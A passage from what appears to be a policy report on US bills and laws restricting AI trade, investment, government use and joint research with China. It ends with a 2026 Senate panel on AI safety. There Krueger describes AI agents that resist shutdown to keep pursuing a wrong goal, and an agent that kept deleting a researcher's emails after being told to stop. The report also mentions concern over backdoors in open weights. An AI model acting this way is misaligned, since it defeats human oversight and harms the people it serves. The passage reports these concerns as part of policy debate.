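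| Owning part of certain Chinese AI entities, or lending to them (section 5) | One year after enactment | If wilful, 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; otherwise civil penalties |

Hawley borrows the penalties for trade from the Export Control Reform Act and those for investment from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. Both include prison terms. He wrote separate penalties for research. Besides the fines in the table, offenders could not receive federal grants or loans for five years, and the government could sue them for three times its losses and a further fine.

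Permanent residents, such as a Chinese-born professor with a green card, could also be deported if convicted of the research offence. The offence carries no prison term, but Hawley's bill would add it to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, and a conviction for one can lead to deportation.

The investment ban is narrower than the research ban because it covers only Chinese AI entities that also support military-civil fusion, help develop surveillance or are "implicated in human rights abuses". An American could legally buy shares in a Chinese AI company with none of these links, but could not run an experiment with its engineers. Gupta and Reddie overstate this part of the bill when they object to a blanket ban on AI investment in China, but they are right that Hawley never defines "implicated".

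### Would downloading a model mean prison?

Press coverage of the trade ban focused on the penalties for downloading Chinese models. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that anyone who knowingly downloaded one could face up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both. Those maximum penalties are correct, but a prosecutor would have to prove more than the download itself.

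Hawley's bill bans "importation" without defining it. Import law mostly deals with goods, but the bill also covers software and intellectual property, so a court would probably count a download from a server in China as an import. A download from Hugging Face, the American site where many people get open-weight models, is a less clear case because the copy might already be on a server in the United States. The importer would then be whoever had put it there.

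The prosecutor would also have to show that the person acted wilfully, which in criminal law usually means knowing that the act was illegal. This is harder to prove than "knowingly", the word used in the article. A hobbyist who knew she was downloading DeepSeek but had never heard of the ban would probably not be guilty of a crime. She could still face a civil penalty, because the bill does not require wilfulness for those.

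Hawley's bill would not have banned anyone from owning or using a Chinese model already in the country. Airbnb could have kept running the copies of Qwen on its American servers, but its engineers could not have downloaded a newer version from China.

TechInformed reported that companies could also be fined $100 million. That fine comes from the research ban, not the trade ban. A company might face it if it obtained research information directly from a Chinese laboratory along with the model.

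### An exchange of safety results with Tsinghua

The research ban received less attention but would matter more to AI safety specialists. Suppose a professor at an American university has tested how readily several AI models help users write malicious software. A Chinese colleague at Tsinghua has run a similar test on Qwen, and the two agree to email each other their results.

The professor is a "United States person" if she is a citizen or permanent resident, and her university is one too. Tsinghua is an entity of concern simply because it is a Chinese university. Her colleague is a Chinese national who works for Tsinghua.

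Her email would break section 2742(b), which the bill would add to the federal criminal code, in three ways. The section would forbid a United States person to transfer "information relating to research" on AI directly to China, to an entity of concern, or to a Chinese national working for one. Safety testing counts as research because Hawley's bill defines research as systematic study aimed at fuller knowledge of a subject.

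The clause covers transfers "to or from" China, so it also covers the colleague's reply. The professor did not send it, but she agreed to the exchange, and the bill also punishes people who conspire in a transfer or help with one. If the two then combine their figures or design the next test together, section 2742(a) applies too, because it forbids research "in collaboration with" an entity of concern or its Chinese staff.

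Up to this point the professor risks fines and the loss of her federal grants, but not prison. If she wilfully sends the test software too, she could face up to 20 years in prison. Section 3 bans the export of technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and a developer could use the test to train a model that is better at hacking. A bare table of scores is less likely to fall under section 3, although a prosecutor might argue that it would help a developer improve a model. Section 5 does not apply, since neither of them is investing in anything.

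The bill contains no exception for safety work, published results or fundamental research. Publication might still help the professor under the research ban, because the relevant parts of section 2742(b) cover only "direct" transfers. If she posted her scores on an American website and her colleague read them there, she could argue that she had not sent them directly to anyone, which she could not argue if she emailed them to him. Posting the test software would be riskier, because the export ban is not limited to direct transfers. Gupta and Reddie conclude that a researcher who shared code publicly would have exported it as soon as a Chinese entity of concern downloaded it.

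Hawley's bill mentions licences for banned activity only in the penalty clauses of its trade and investment bans. The Commerce Department might be able to permit some exports on that basis, but no clause lets any official permit joint research. The bill does not exempt government scientists either. As worded, a CAISI tester who compared results with the same colleague would commit the same offence, though a court might read in an exception for official duties.

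The university could also be penalised if it helped, for example by organising a workshop where the two compared results. It could be fined up to $100 million and lose federal grants, contracts and licences. For a large research university, losing the grants could cost more than the fine.

### The arguments over the bill

Hawley argued that money and data that reach Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025). He also asked why Washington let companies like Microsoft help China develop AI, according to Latin Times.

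Later investigations partly supported his case. Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek without breaking any rule that the Select Committee could identify, and Georgia Tech lawfully kept its partnership with Tianjin University for years after the Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese university. Both were possible because the rules were narrow. A ban on all joint work would also spare researchers and officials from judging each partner's military ties.

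Hawley's reasoning applies better to exports and joint laboratories than to imports of free model weights, which need not send China any money or data. His office's summary also describes the research ban more narrowly than the bill does. It mentions American companies that do AI research in China or with Chinese companies, but not professors or universities.

Gupta advises the FBI on AI and holds a post at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Gupta and Reddie accept that concern about China's military and government use of AI is legitimate, but their main objection is that Americans and Chinese build much of the world's AI software together. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and vLLM, a tool for running language models efficiently, both contain code from engineers at Chinese organisations. An American company that downloaded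 an update to either might import Chinese AI technology without knowing which lines of code came from China.

They doubt that companies could check. The government began requiring inventories of software components in 2021, but it and the private sector still struggle to trace where code comes from. Enforcement would fall to small, understaffed teams in the Justice and Commerce Departments, and the government is short of AI specialists.

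The authors also warn that separation could strengthen Chinese technology. China is developing MindSpore, its own alternative to PyTorch, and has adapted it carefully to Huawei's chips. If the same engineers had worked on PyTorch, they might have improved it for users of every kind of chip. The objection is plausible, but American export controls would give China reasons to support Huawei's chips whatever Congress did.

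Their argument that Americans seek out Chinese co-authors more often than the reverse is weaker. It relies on the finding that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while only 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author. But each joint paper counts once for each country, so the percentages differ because China publishes almost twice as many papers. They do not indicate who approached whom. The 19% figure does show how much American research the ban would disrupt.

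Gupta and Reddie also ask whether Chinese students could still work in American laboratories. Hawley's wording would let a professor work with a Chinese student whose only employer was the American university, because nationality alone does not trigger the ban. But a student still finishing a paper with her old department in Beijing might be working "on behalf of" an entity of concern, and a cautious university could decide not to take the risk.

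Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the bill's aim as well as its drafting. He told 404 Media that it was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI.

The bill made no visible progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and nobody filed an amendment, according to LegiScan's page on the bill (2025). *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics, lists no cosponsors and no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027. One of Hawley's aims did advance through the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which restricts American investment abroad in AI and certain other technologies, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and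 Cybersecurity* (2025).

### Bans on government use

Narrower proposals attracted sponsors from both parties. They concern what the government and its contractors buy and run, and parts of them became law.

| Measure | Sponsors or origin | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, February 2025 | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Darin LaHood (Republican) | DeepSeek's app on federal devices | Introduced |
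| No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | House: John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi, LaHood, Ritchie Torres. Senate: Rick Scott, Gary Peters | Federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Introduced |
| NDAA for 2026, section 1532 | Enacted by Congress | DeepSeek and High-Flyer AI at the Pentagon and in its contracts | Law since 18 December 2025 |
| NDAA for 2026, section 6604 | Enacted by Congress | DeepSeek's app on intelligence agencies' national security systems | Law since 18 December 2025 |
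| Senate NDAA for 2027, section 1651 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Models from ten Chinese developers at the Pentagon | Still a proposal in October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act, October 2026 | Gottheimer, Nick LaLota (Republican) | Chinese models, and software that relies on them, across the federal government | Introduced |

Gottheimer and LaHood introduced a bill within weeks of R1's release. It would require agencies to remove the DeepSeek app, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). Without waiting for Congress, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January and February 2025, and the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it.

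Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who had recommended a federal purchasing ban in their DeepSeek report that April, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June. Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) describes it as a prohibition on federal use, but the sponsors' text, the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), is milder. A federal council on purchasing security would list AI from adversary countries, and the White House budget office would publish the list. Agencies would then have to "review and consider" whether to exclude the listed products, a requirement they could meet while still keeping a product.

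The list could include companies based outside China, because the bill's definition of an adversary entity covers any company in which a Chinese investor owns at least 20%. Agencies could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions if they notified the budget office and Congress. The House sent the bill to its Oversight Committee. In November 2026, Moolenaar was still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, so there was evidently no such ban yet.

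Congress did act on DeepSeek in Section 1532 of the 2026 NDAA, which gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment firm that funded it. The section covers downloaded weights as well as the app. Contractors may not use these models to carry out Pentagon contracts but may use them in other business.

The enacted text of section 1532, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, bans only DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI outright. For other Chinese companies, the defence secretary had to "consider" issuing guidance against models that he judged a security risk. Without that guidance, section 1532 does not stop a contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen on a Pentagon project. Summaries by WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service make the section sound broader than it is by describing it as a ban on AI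 from China and three other countries.

The same law has a separate rule for the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires standards for removing the "DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from their national security systems. This may leave a gap, because an agency that ran R1's weights inside its own software could argue that it was not using the application. The privacy accusations against DeepSeek, however, mostly concern the app.

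The Senate's section 1651 would close the larger gap at the Pentagon. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the section names Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent, Huawei and four other developers alongside DeepSeek. It also covers models substantially derived from theirs through further training, distillation or merging. Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere built on a Moonshot base, would probably be covered even though Anysphere is American. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 NDAA, but the Senate version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

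Gottheimer and LaLota's China FIREWALL Act would apply a similar rule to the whole government. An American company could lose federal customers for a product built on a Chinese model, even if it ran the model on its own servers. A company that sells the same software to agencies and private customers might then drop the Chinese model altogether to avoid maintaining two versions.

Senator Tom Cotton urged the Trump administration to ban contractors from using Chinese AI. He argued that developers could hide backdoors in open weights and that audits offered only "limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed that the government could use purchasing bans, but told CNBC that banning China's open models was "ultimately impossible", Slashdot reports.

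By November 2026, the administration was considering a lighter measure for private companies. The Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. Officials hoped publicity would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. It was unclear whether the plan had much support inside the administration.

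### Rules on products and rules on people

None of the government-use measures would stop the professor from exchanging test results with her Tsinghua colleague. If she had a Pentagon contract, section 1532 would bar her from using DeepSeek's model on it, but not from discussing the model with a Chinese scientist. The defence secretary could also waive the ban for research or for testing needed for national security. The No Adversarial AI Act and the China FIREWALL Act have research exceptions too, because officials cannot assess a Chinese model without running it.

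Hawley's bill would let a professor keep using a Chinese model she already had, but she could not ask its developers at Tsinghua why it had failed a safety test. Under a product ban, an agency can choose a substitute, but a researcher who wants to know how a Chinese laboratory trained its safeguards may have nobody else to ask.

Congress has restricted some work with Chinese institutions by placing conditions on public money rather than making the work a crime. Section 215 of the 2026 NDAA, for example, continues to limit Pentagon funding for fundamental research when a participant receives support from an institution on a government list, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

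## Limits on federally funded research with China

Hawley's S. 321 would make joint AI research with China a federal offence. Congress more often leaves such work legal but refuses to fund it. It has restricted NASA this way since 2011, and in 2025 Moolenaar tried to extend a version of the restriction to every university scientist with a federal grant.

### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011, Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, added a condition to a spending law that stopped NASA from using its money for bilateral work with China. The condition, known as the Wolf Amendment, expires with the funding it covers, so Congress has had to renew it regularly. Agencies began fiscal 2027 on a stopgap budget. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend that budget to 19 March 2027. Stopgaps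 normally keep the previous year's conditions in force, so the Wolf Amendment probably still applies.

The fiscal 2026 text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars NASA and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

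Either office can make an exception without a vote in Congress, but it must first consult the FBI. It must then certify that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that the office's staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must send the certification to the appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, along with the agenda, main participants, place and date. The committees cannot veto the activity, but they have a month to object and they write the agency's next budget.

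The best-known dispute over the amendment arose because NASA applied it too broadly. The agency's Ames Research Center was due to host a conference on the Kepler space telescope in November 2013. The organisers turned away Chinese nationals, including some who worked at American universities, and several prominent American astronomers withdrew in protest. Wolf wrote to NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, that the agency had misread the law, which restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies but did not stop individuals from attending a conference open to many countries. NASA reversed the decision and let the Chinese scientists apply again.

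Wolf was partly responsible for the agency's caution. Earlier that year he had publicised security concerns about a Chinese researcher at another NASA centre, and NASA had tightened access to its sites. After that, officials had little reason to test how much the law allowed. The episode is a clear case of a chilling effect, although it ended within weeks once Wolf, the law's author, explained what he had meant.

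NASA has since allowed some narrow exchanges with China. In 2019 it coordinated with China's space agency so that an American lunar orbiter could observe the Chang'e-4 landing site. In 2021 the two agencies exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of a collision. In 2023 NASA certified to Congress that scientists it funds could apply to study the Moon rocks that China's Chang'e-5 mission had brought back, and two American universities later received samples.

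The Mars exchange is the closest of these to technical contact on AI safety, because both sides wanted to prevent an accident and neither had to trust the other much. But a spacecraft's orbit reveals little about how to build the spacecraft, whereas a test for dangerous AI capabilities may show a developer what to improve. That would make it much harder to certify that sharing the test posed "no risk". The 30 days' notice would also delay a warning too long if people were already misusing a model.

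The amendment's restriction on OSTP is less secure. In 2011 the office took part in official talks with China despite the restriction. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use a funding condition to stop the president from choosing who conducts his diplomacy, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that OSTP had broken the law. Congress kept the office in the amendment. The disagreement matters for AI because OSTP advises the president on it.

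### What the SAFE Research Act would have done

The Wolf Amendment restricts two agencies' own activities, but Moolenaar wanted to restrict the scientists whom agencies fund. In August 2025, drawing on the Select Committee's university investigations, he offered the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to the House's NDAA for fiscal 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), as offered, covers federal grants and contracts for university research in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It would bar agencies from funding a scientist who is affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose research collaborator is. "Affiliation" includes any partnership, agreement, or research or teaching relationship, so a guest professorship would count.

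A Chinese organisation could qualify as hostile in three ways:

- It appears on any of 12 government lists, including the Entity List and the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies and of problematic research institutions.
- It is under the Chinese government's control, jurisdiction or influence, and it performs or supports certain functions. These include military modernisation, surveillance, censorship and the development of "critical technologies, or dual-use items".
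- It takes part in a Chinese talent recruitment programme, or has done so in the past ten years.

Every organisation in China is under the government's jurisdiction, so only an organisation's functions would matter in the second case. No agency publishes a list of organisations that perform those functions. A university lawyer would have to decide whether Tsinghua, for example, supports military modernisation or develops critical technologies. Deciding that it does neither would put the university's grants at risk.

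The ban covered affiliations held in the five years before an application, except those that ended within 90 days of the law's enactment. If the act had been part of the NDAA that became law on 18 December 2025, a professor with a visiting post at a blacklisted Chinese university would have had until 18 March 2026 to give it up. If she had left in June 2026 instead, she could not have successfully applied for a new grant until June 2031.

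The rule is harder to apply to co-authors. If a professor has written a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua, the affiliation that counts against her might be his job there, which she cannot end. AIP interprets the 90-day rule as a chance to cut such connections, which was probably the intention, but the wording does not make this clear.

Grant holders would also have had to avoid these affiliations during the grant. For five years afterwards, they could not have shared unpublished results or expertise from the project with a hostile entity unless a senior official approved in writing. Their universities would have had to certify every year that nobody had done so.

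Under the clause aimed at joint institutes, a university that kept any covered partnership with a hostile entity would lose all its Pentagon funding, even if the partnership was in teaching and the funding was for unrelated laboratory work. Covered partnerships included those giving access to the university's data, AI models or software.

An agency head or an official of at least assistant secretary rank could waive either ban case by case in the interests of national security. The agency had to explain the waiver to Congress within 30 days of making the award. An AI safety project might have qualified, but its supporters would have had to persuade a senior political appointee to sign a justification that the Select Committee could read.

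### The arguments, and what survived in the 2026 law

The House passed its NDAA with the act included on 10 September 2025. Moolenaar argued that the act would "stop our tax dollars from aiding our adversaries" and end joint institutes, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee described the act's targets as universities and researchers that collaborate with China's military and intelligence services. The text covers a broader group, since a censorship office or a participant in a talent programme could also count as hostile.

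The sponsors had evidence that existing rules were too weak, such as Georgia Tech's long and lawful partnership with blacklisted Tianjin University. A rule based on research funding would have forced Georgia Tech to choose between the partnership and federal research money much earlier.

The Association of American Universities (AAU) and APLU, which represents public universities, led the opposition. In a joint letter of 15 October 2025, they objected to the act's "enormously broad definitions", which they thought would force universities to cut ties with many foreign institutions. According to AAU, they also predicted that the disclosure rules would have an "unquestionable chilling effect". Applicants would have had to list five years of collaborators, gifts, conferences and travel, including holidays, involving China or another adversary country, even if no hostile entity was involved.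 Agencies could then have used the answers in deciding who received grants, so even a lawful trip might have hurt an application.

Scientific publishers complained that the act treated joint publication as presumptive evidence of collaboration with a hostile entity. STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, added that it would penalise researchers for their citation practices. The text does count co-authors as collaborators, but the version Moolenaar offered does not mention citations.

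BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) describes a study in which researchers at the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed 8,575 tumours from 90 datasets to look for new immunotherapy targets. BioCentury writes that the act would have barred this collaboration. The act probably would not have applied to the institute's own staff, because they work for the government and the act covers awards to people at universities. But a university team with a federal grant could have lost its funding for the same work.

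In another letter published by AAU, higher education groups acknowledged that foreign governments use espionage and "malign influence" against American universities, but called the act "problematically broad" and duplicative. AAU and APLU supported extending the Pentagon's existing research security policy. Their main dispute with Moolenaar was therefore over which ties should disqualify a scientist from funding, and whether universities could identify those ties in advance.

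AAMC's *House Passes NDAA Conference Agreement* reports that House and Senate negotiators left the act out of the final bill, which the House passed 312 to 112 on 10 December. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) credits a campaign that included a letter from more than 750 scholars. The campaign may have helped, but the negotiators also removed other research limits, two of which AIP lists. One would have barred universities with Pentagon research funding from contracting with adversary countries or foreign entities of concern from 2027. The other would have barred lead scientists on defence projects from working with such entities for three years.

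The final law keeps section 215, the milder limit on Pentagon research funding, for another year and still allows waivers. Congress also asked for an updated list of Chinese universities that conduct military research, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*. The list restricts nobody by itself, but lawmakers can refer to it when they write the next bill.

### The 2026 revival

In May 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced a successor bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. Moolenaar said it would turn the Trump administration's research security measures into law, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research from China* (2026). He wanted universities to avoid working with China on technology with both civilian and military uses because it might eventually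 be used against the United States.

The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), answers some of the objections to the earlier act.

| | SAFE Research Act, 2025 | SIRA Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | University scientists; whole universities for Pentagon money | Any person or organisation working under a federal research award |
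| Which foreign partners | Organisations on 12 lists, plus any that fit a broad description | Organisations on 14 named lists or other official lists of the same kind, and people associated with them |
| What the government refuses | The award itself | Use of the award for joint work |
| Past ties | Five years, unless ended within 90 days of enactment | Not covered |
| After the award ends | Five years of limits on sharing unpublished work | Not covered |
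| Grounds for a waiver | National security | National security, or a defined scientific, health or security purpose that needs the collaboration |

A university could check a partner against official lists instead of guessing whether it supported military modernisation. A professor could also work with a listed institution on a separate project that used no federal money. Under the earlier act, she might have lost all her grants for doing so. The second ground for a waiver would suit some safety research. If only a model's Chinese developers could explain why its safeguards failed, American scientists could argue that they had no other way to find out.

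SIRA is broader in other respects. It applies to companies as well as universities, and its lists include organisations from many countries besides China. It counts co-authorship, sharing data and exchanging results as "research collaboration". The law firm Choate's *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) warns that this would cover routine activities that current law does not. The bill also does not define a person "associated with" a listed organisation, so a Chinese scientist at an unlisted institute might count because of a part-time post at a listed university.

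The House referred the bill to its Science Committee, and Moolenaar also submitted the text as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*. The table in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists more than a thousand submitted amendments, and the Rules Committee allowed 320 to reach the floor. It is unclear whether Moolenaar's was one of them. The House passed the NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

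Section 220 of the Senate committee's version would instead replace several overlapping rules on academic research with one permanent Pentagon programme, AAU reports. Universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding would need a chief research security officer. As of June, AAU had not decided whether it liked the idea. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed.

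### The Pentagon's list and the October letter

One of the lists in both of Moolenaar's bills comes from section 1286 of the 2019 NDAA. The Pentagon uses it to name foreign universities and other institutions that it considers a risk to American research, along with talent recruitment programmes. The SIRA Act describes the test for listing a Chinese institution as whether it is affiliated with military-civil fusion or supports it. A listing can decide whether a Pentagon-funded scientist may work with an institution, but it does not bind a scientist whose grant comes from the National Science Foundation.

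The Pentagon has been enforcing its research rules more strictly. In August 2026 it ordered 30 American universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties with Chinese entities of concern. Moolenaar approved and said universities that repeatedly ignored the rules should face "real consequences", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

On 14 October he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to expand the list. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026) gives the additions he wanted:

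- 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that the committee considers core defence partners
- 62 laboratories, including national defence laboratories
- 58 universities
- 22 talent programmes, some of them in AI and quantum technology
- The China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese students to study abroad, and scholars affiliated with it

He argued that gaps in the list mattered more now that the Pentagon relied on it. If an institution does military research but is missing from the list, even a university that checks carefully will approve a partnership with it. That is a good reason to keep the list complete, but a weaker one for adding a whole university because a defence agency helps supervise it.

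The committee's announcement gives only totals and leaves the names to an annex, so it does not show whether any Chinese AI safety body is on the list or proposed for it. Moolenaar wants to add universities that SASTIND, the state agency for the defence industry, helps to run or support. The committee classifies Tsinghua and Peking universities, both members of CnAISDA, in this group, so they would fit the request unless the Pentagon already lists them.

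The Institute of Automation, another CnAISDA member, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but only 14 of the academy's many institutes are on Moolenaar's list. The other bodies fit the announcement's categories less well. CAICT is a ministry think tank, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is neither a university nor a defence laboratory. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is a laboratory, but the announcement emphasises those with a national defence designation.

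If the Pentagon added Tsinghua to its list, an American with a defence grant would probably need a waiver to test AI models with a colleague there. If Congress also passed the SIRA Act, the listing would apply to grants from every federal agency, so Moolenaar's letter could lead to restrictions on far more than the research the Pentagon funds.

He has also asked for anyone funded by the China Scholarship Council to be barred from Pentagon-funded research, citing concerns about surveillance of students and ideological control. The ban would apply to individuals, so a doctoral student on one of the council's scholarships could not join a defence-funded project on AI reliability in California, even if her home university had no military ties.

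### The law on CAISI's foreign contacts

Neither the Wolf Amendment nor the limits on grants stop CAISI's own staff from working with a Chinese institute. The amendment names NASA and OSTP but not the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. No founding statute sets out which foreign bodies CAISI may deal with.

However, the spending text that contains the amendment has a separate clause on travel. Every three months, Commerce must report to the appropriations committees any official trip to China by any employee, and its purpose. Commerce would have to report the trip if a CAISI tester flew to Beijing to compare methods with CAICT. The clause does not cover a video call or a meeting in Singapore.

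The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If they joined OSTP, the Wolf Amendment would apply to them, and they would need a certification for bilateral work with China that would not require one at Commerce.

Congress is considering several bills that would give CAISI a basis in law. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, planned to reintroduce the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry. A copy of the bill from the Senate Commerce Committee includes a section on international coalitions for AI standards.

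MeriTalk reports that what is apparently the same bill would bar China from the standards coalitions unless it met certain trade conditions, and would bar entities under a foreign adversary's control from using NIST's resources. FedScoop quotes a draft summary of an AI bill that would likewise have NIST and the Energy Department build coalitions with "like-minded governments" and would expressly exclude China.

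A framework House members drafted in June 2026 would have CAISI monitor foreign competitors, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A House Science Committee (2026) text from the same month would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST.

The Senate terms would not clearly forbid technical contact, because two institutes comparing test results are not a coalition agreeing on standards. Trade conditions also have little to do with whether such a comparison is safe. The bar on NIST's resources could matter more. CAICT is part of a Chinese ministry, so it would almost certainly count as controlled by an adversary. CAISI might then be unable to let CAICT use an American test set or testing facility, although it might still be allowed to call CAICT to warn it about a dangerous model.

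## Senator Sanders's 2026 panel with Chinese AI safety scientists

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a public discussion of AI safety with Chinese scientists at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, attended in person. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from Beijing. No law or funding condition bars American politicians from holding such discussions. On the same day, two House chairmen wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models.

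The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes the audience in the room as mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

A month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress regulates AI. Many critics of the panel treated it and the bill as one project.

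### What the four speakers argued

Sanders began by asking whether scientists exaggerate when they put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk was much higher than 20% if development stayed unregulated, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acted, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

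Krueger explained how people might lose control of AI. Companies are building agents that work for long periods without supervision, but researchers cannot reliably give these agents the right goals or detect when the goals are wrong. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might resist being switched off because it could then no longer pursue that goal. He gave the example of a researcher at Meta whose AI agent kept deleting her emails after she repeatedly told it to stop.

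Domestically, Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as drug companies, carmakers and sandwich shops must. He also argued that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. Reagan and Gorbachev both knew that nuclear war would be suicidal, and Tegmark expected Washington and Beijing to reach the same view of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every task.

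Zeng had joined Tegmark and Xue in a statement against building superintelligence. He told Sanders that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep it safe. He also argued that completely safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's work on the limits of mathematical proof. That work shows that no single method can settle every question about every program, but it does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe in some defined respect. Zeng's practical advice, to make systems as safe as possible before making them more powerful, remains sound without the mathematical argument. He was more hopeful than Krueger and thought a superintelligence might become "super altruistic" if humans improved their own conduct first.

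Xue, speaking about policy, described international efforts as fragmented and blamed uncertainty about the risks, slow rule-making and geopolitical rivalry. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries and suggested "safe zones" in which their scientists could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), the version of his answers published by his own Institute for AI International Governance, specifies "protocols for emergencies".

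He described Chinese regulation favourably, though he admitted "weaknesses and problems". He said that the government issues rules quickly and revises them later, and that recent ones were meant to keep online information accurate. Sanders did not ask about political censorship, which Chinese law also requires of AI companies, so viewers heard only about the parts of the system that might appeal to American parents.

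The panel was a public conversation about why technical contact would be useful, and the speakers exchanged almost no technical information themselves. The only technical details came from Zeng, who mentioned ForesightSafety Bench, his institute's benchmark, and the 94 classes of AI threat that its researchers had identified. He said they could match every class to some human behaviour that AI had picked up from human data. He gave no test questions, methods or model scores. Nobody discussed chips or export controls.

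### The critics

Most of the attacks came before the panelists had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He compared this to "channeling Hugo Chavez", the late Venezuelan president, for economic advice, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Bessent saw the real threat to AI safety as letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

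The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning", Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, claimed that China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back.

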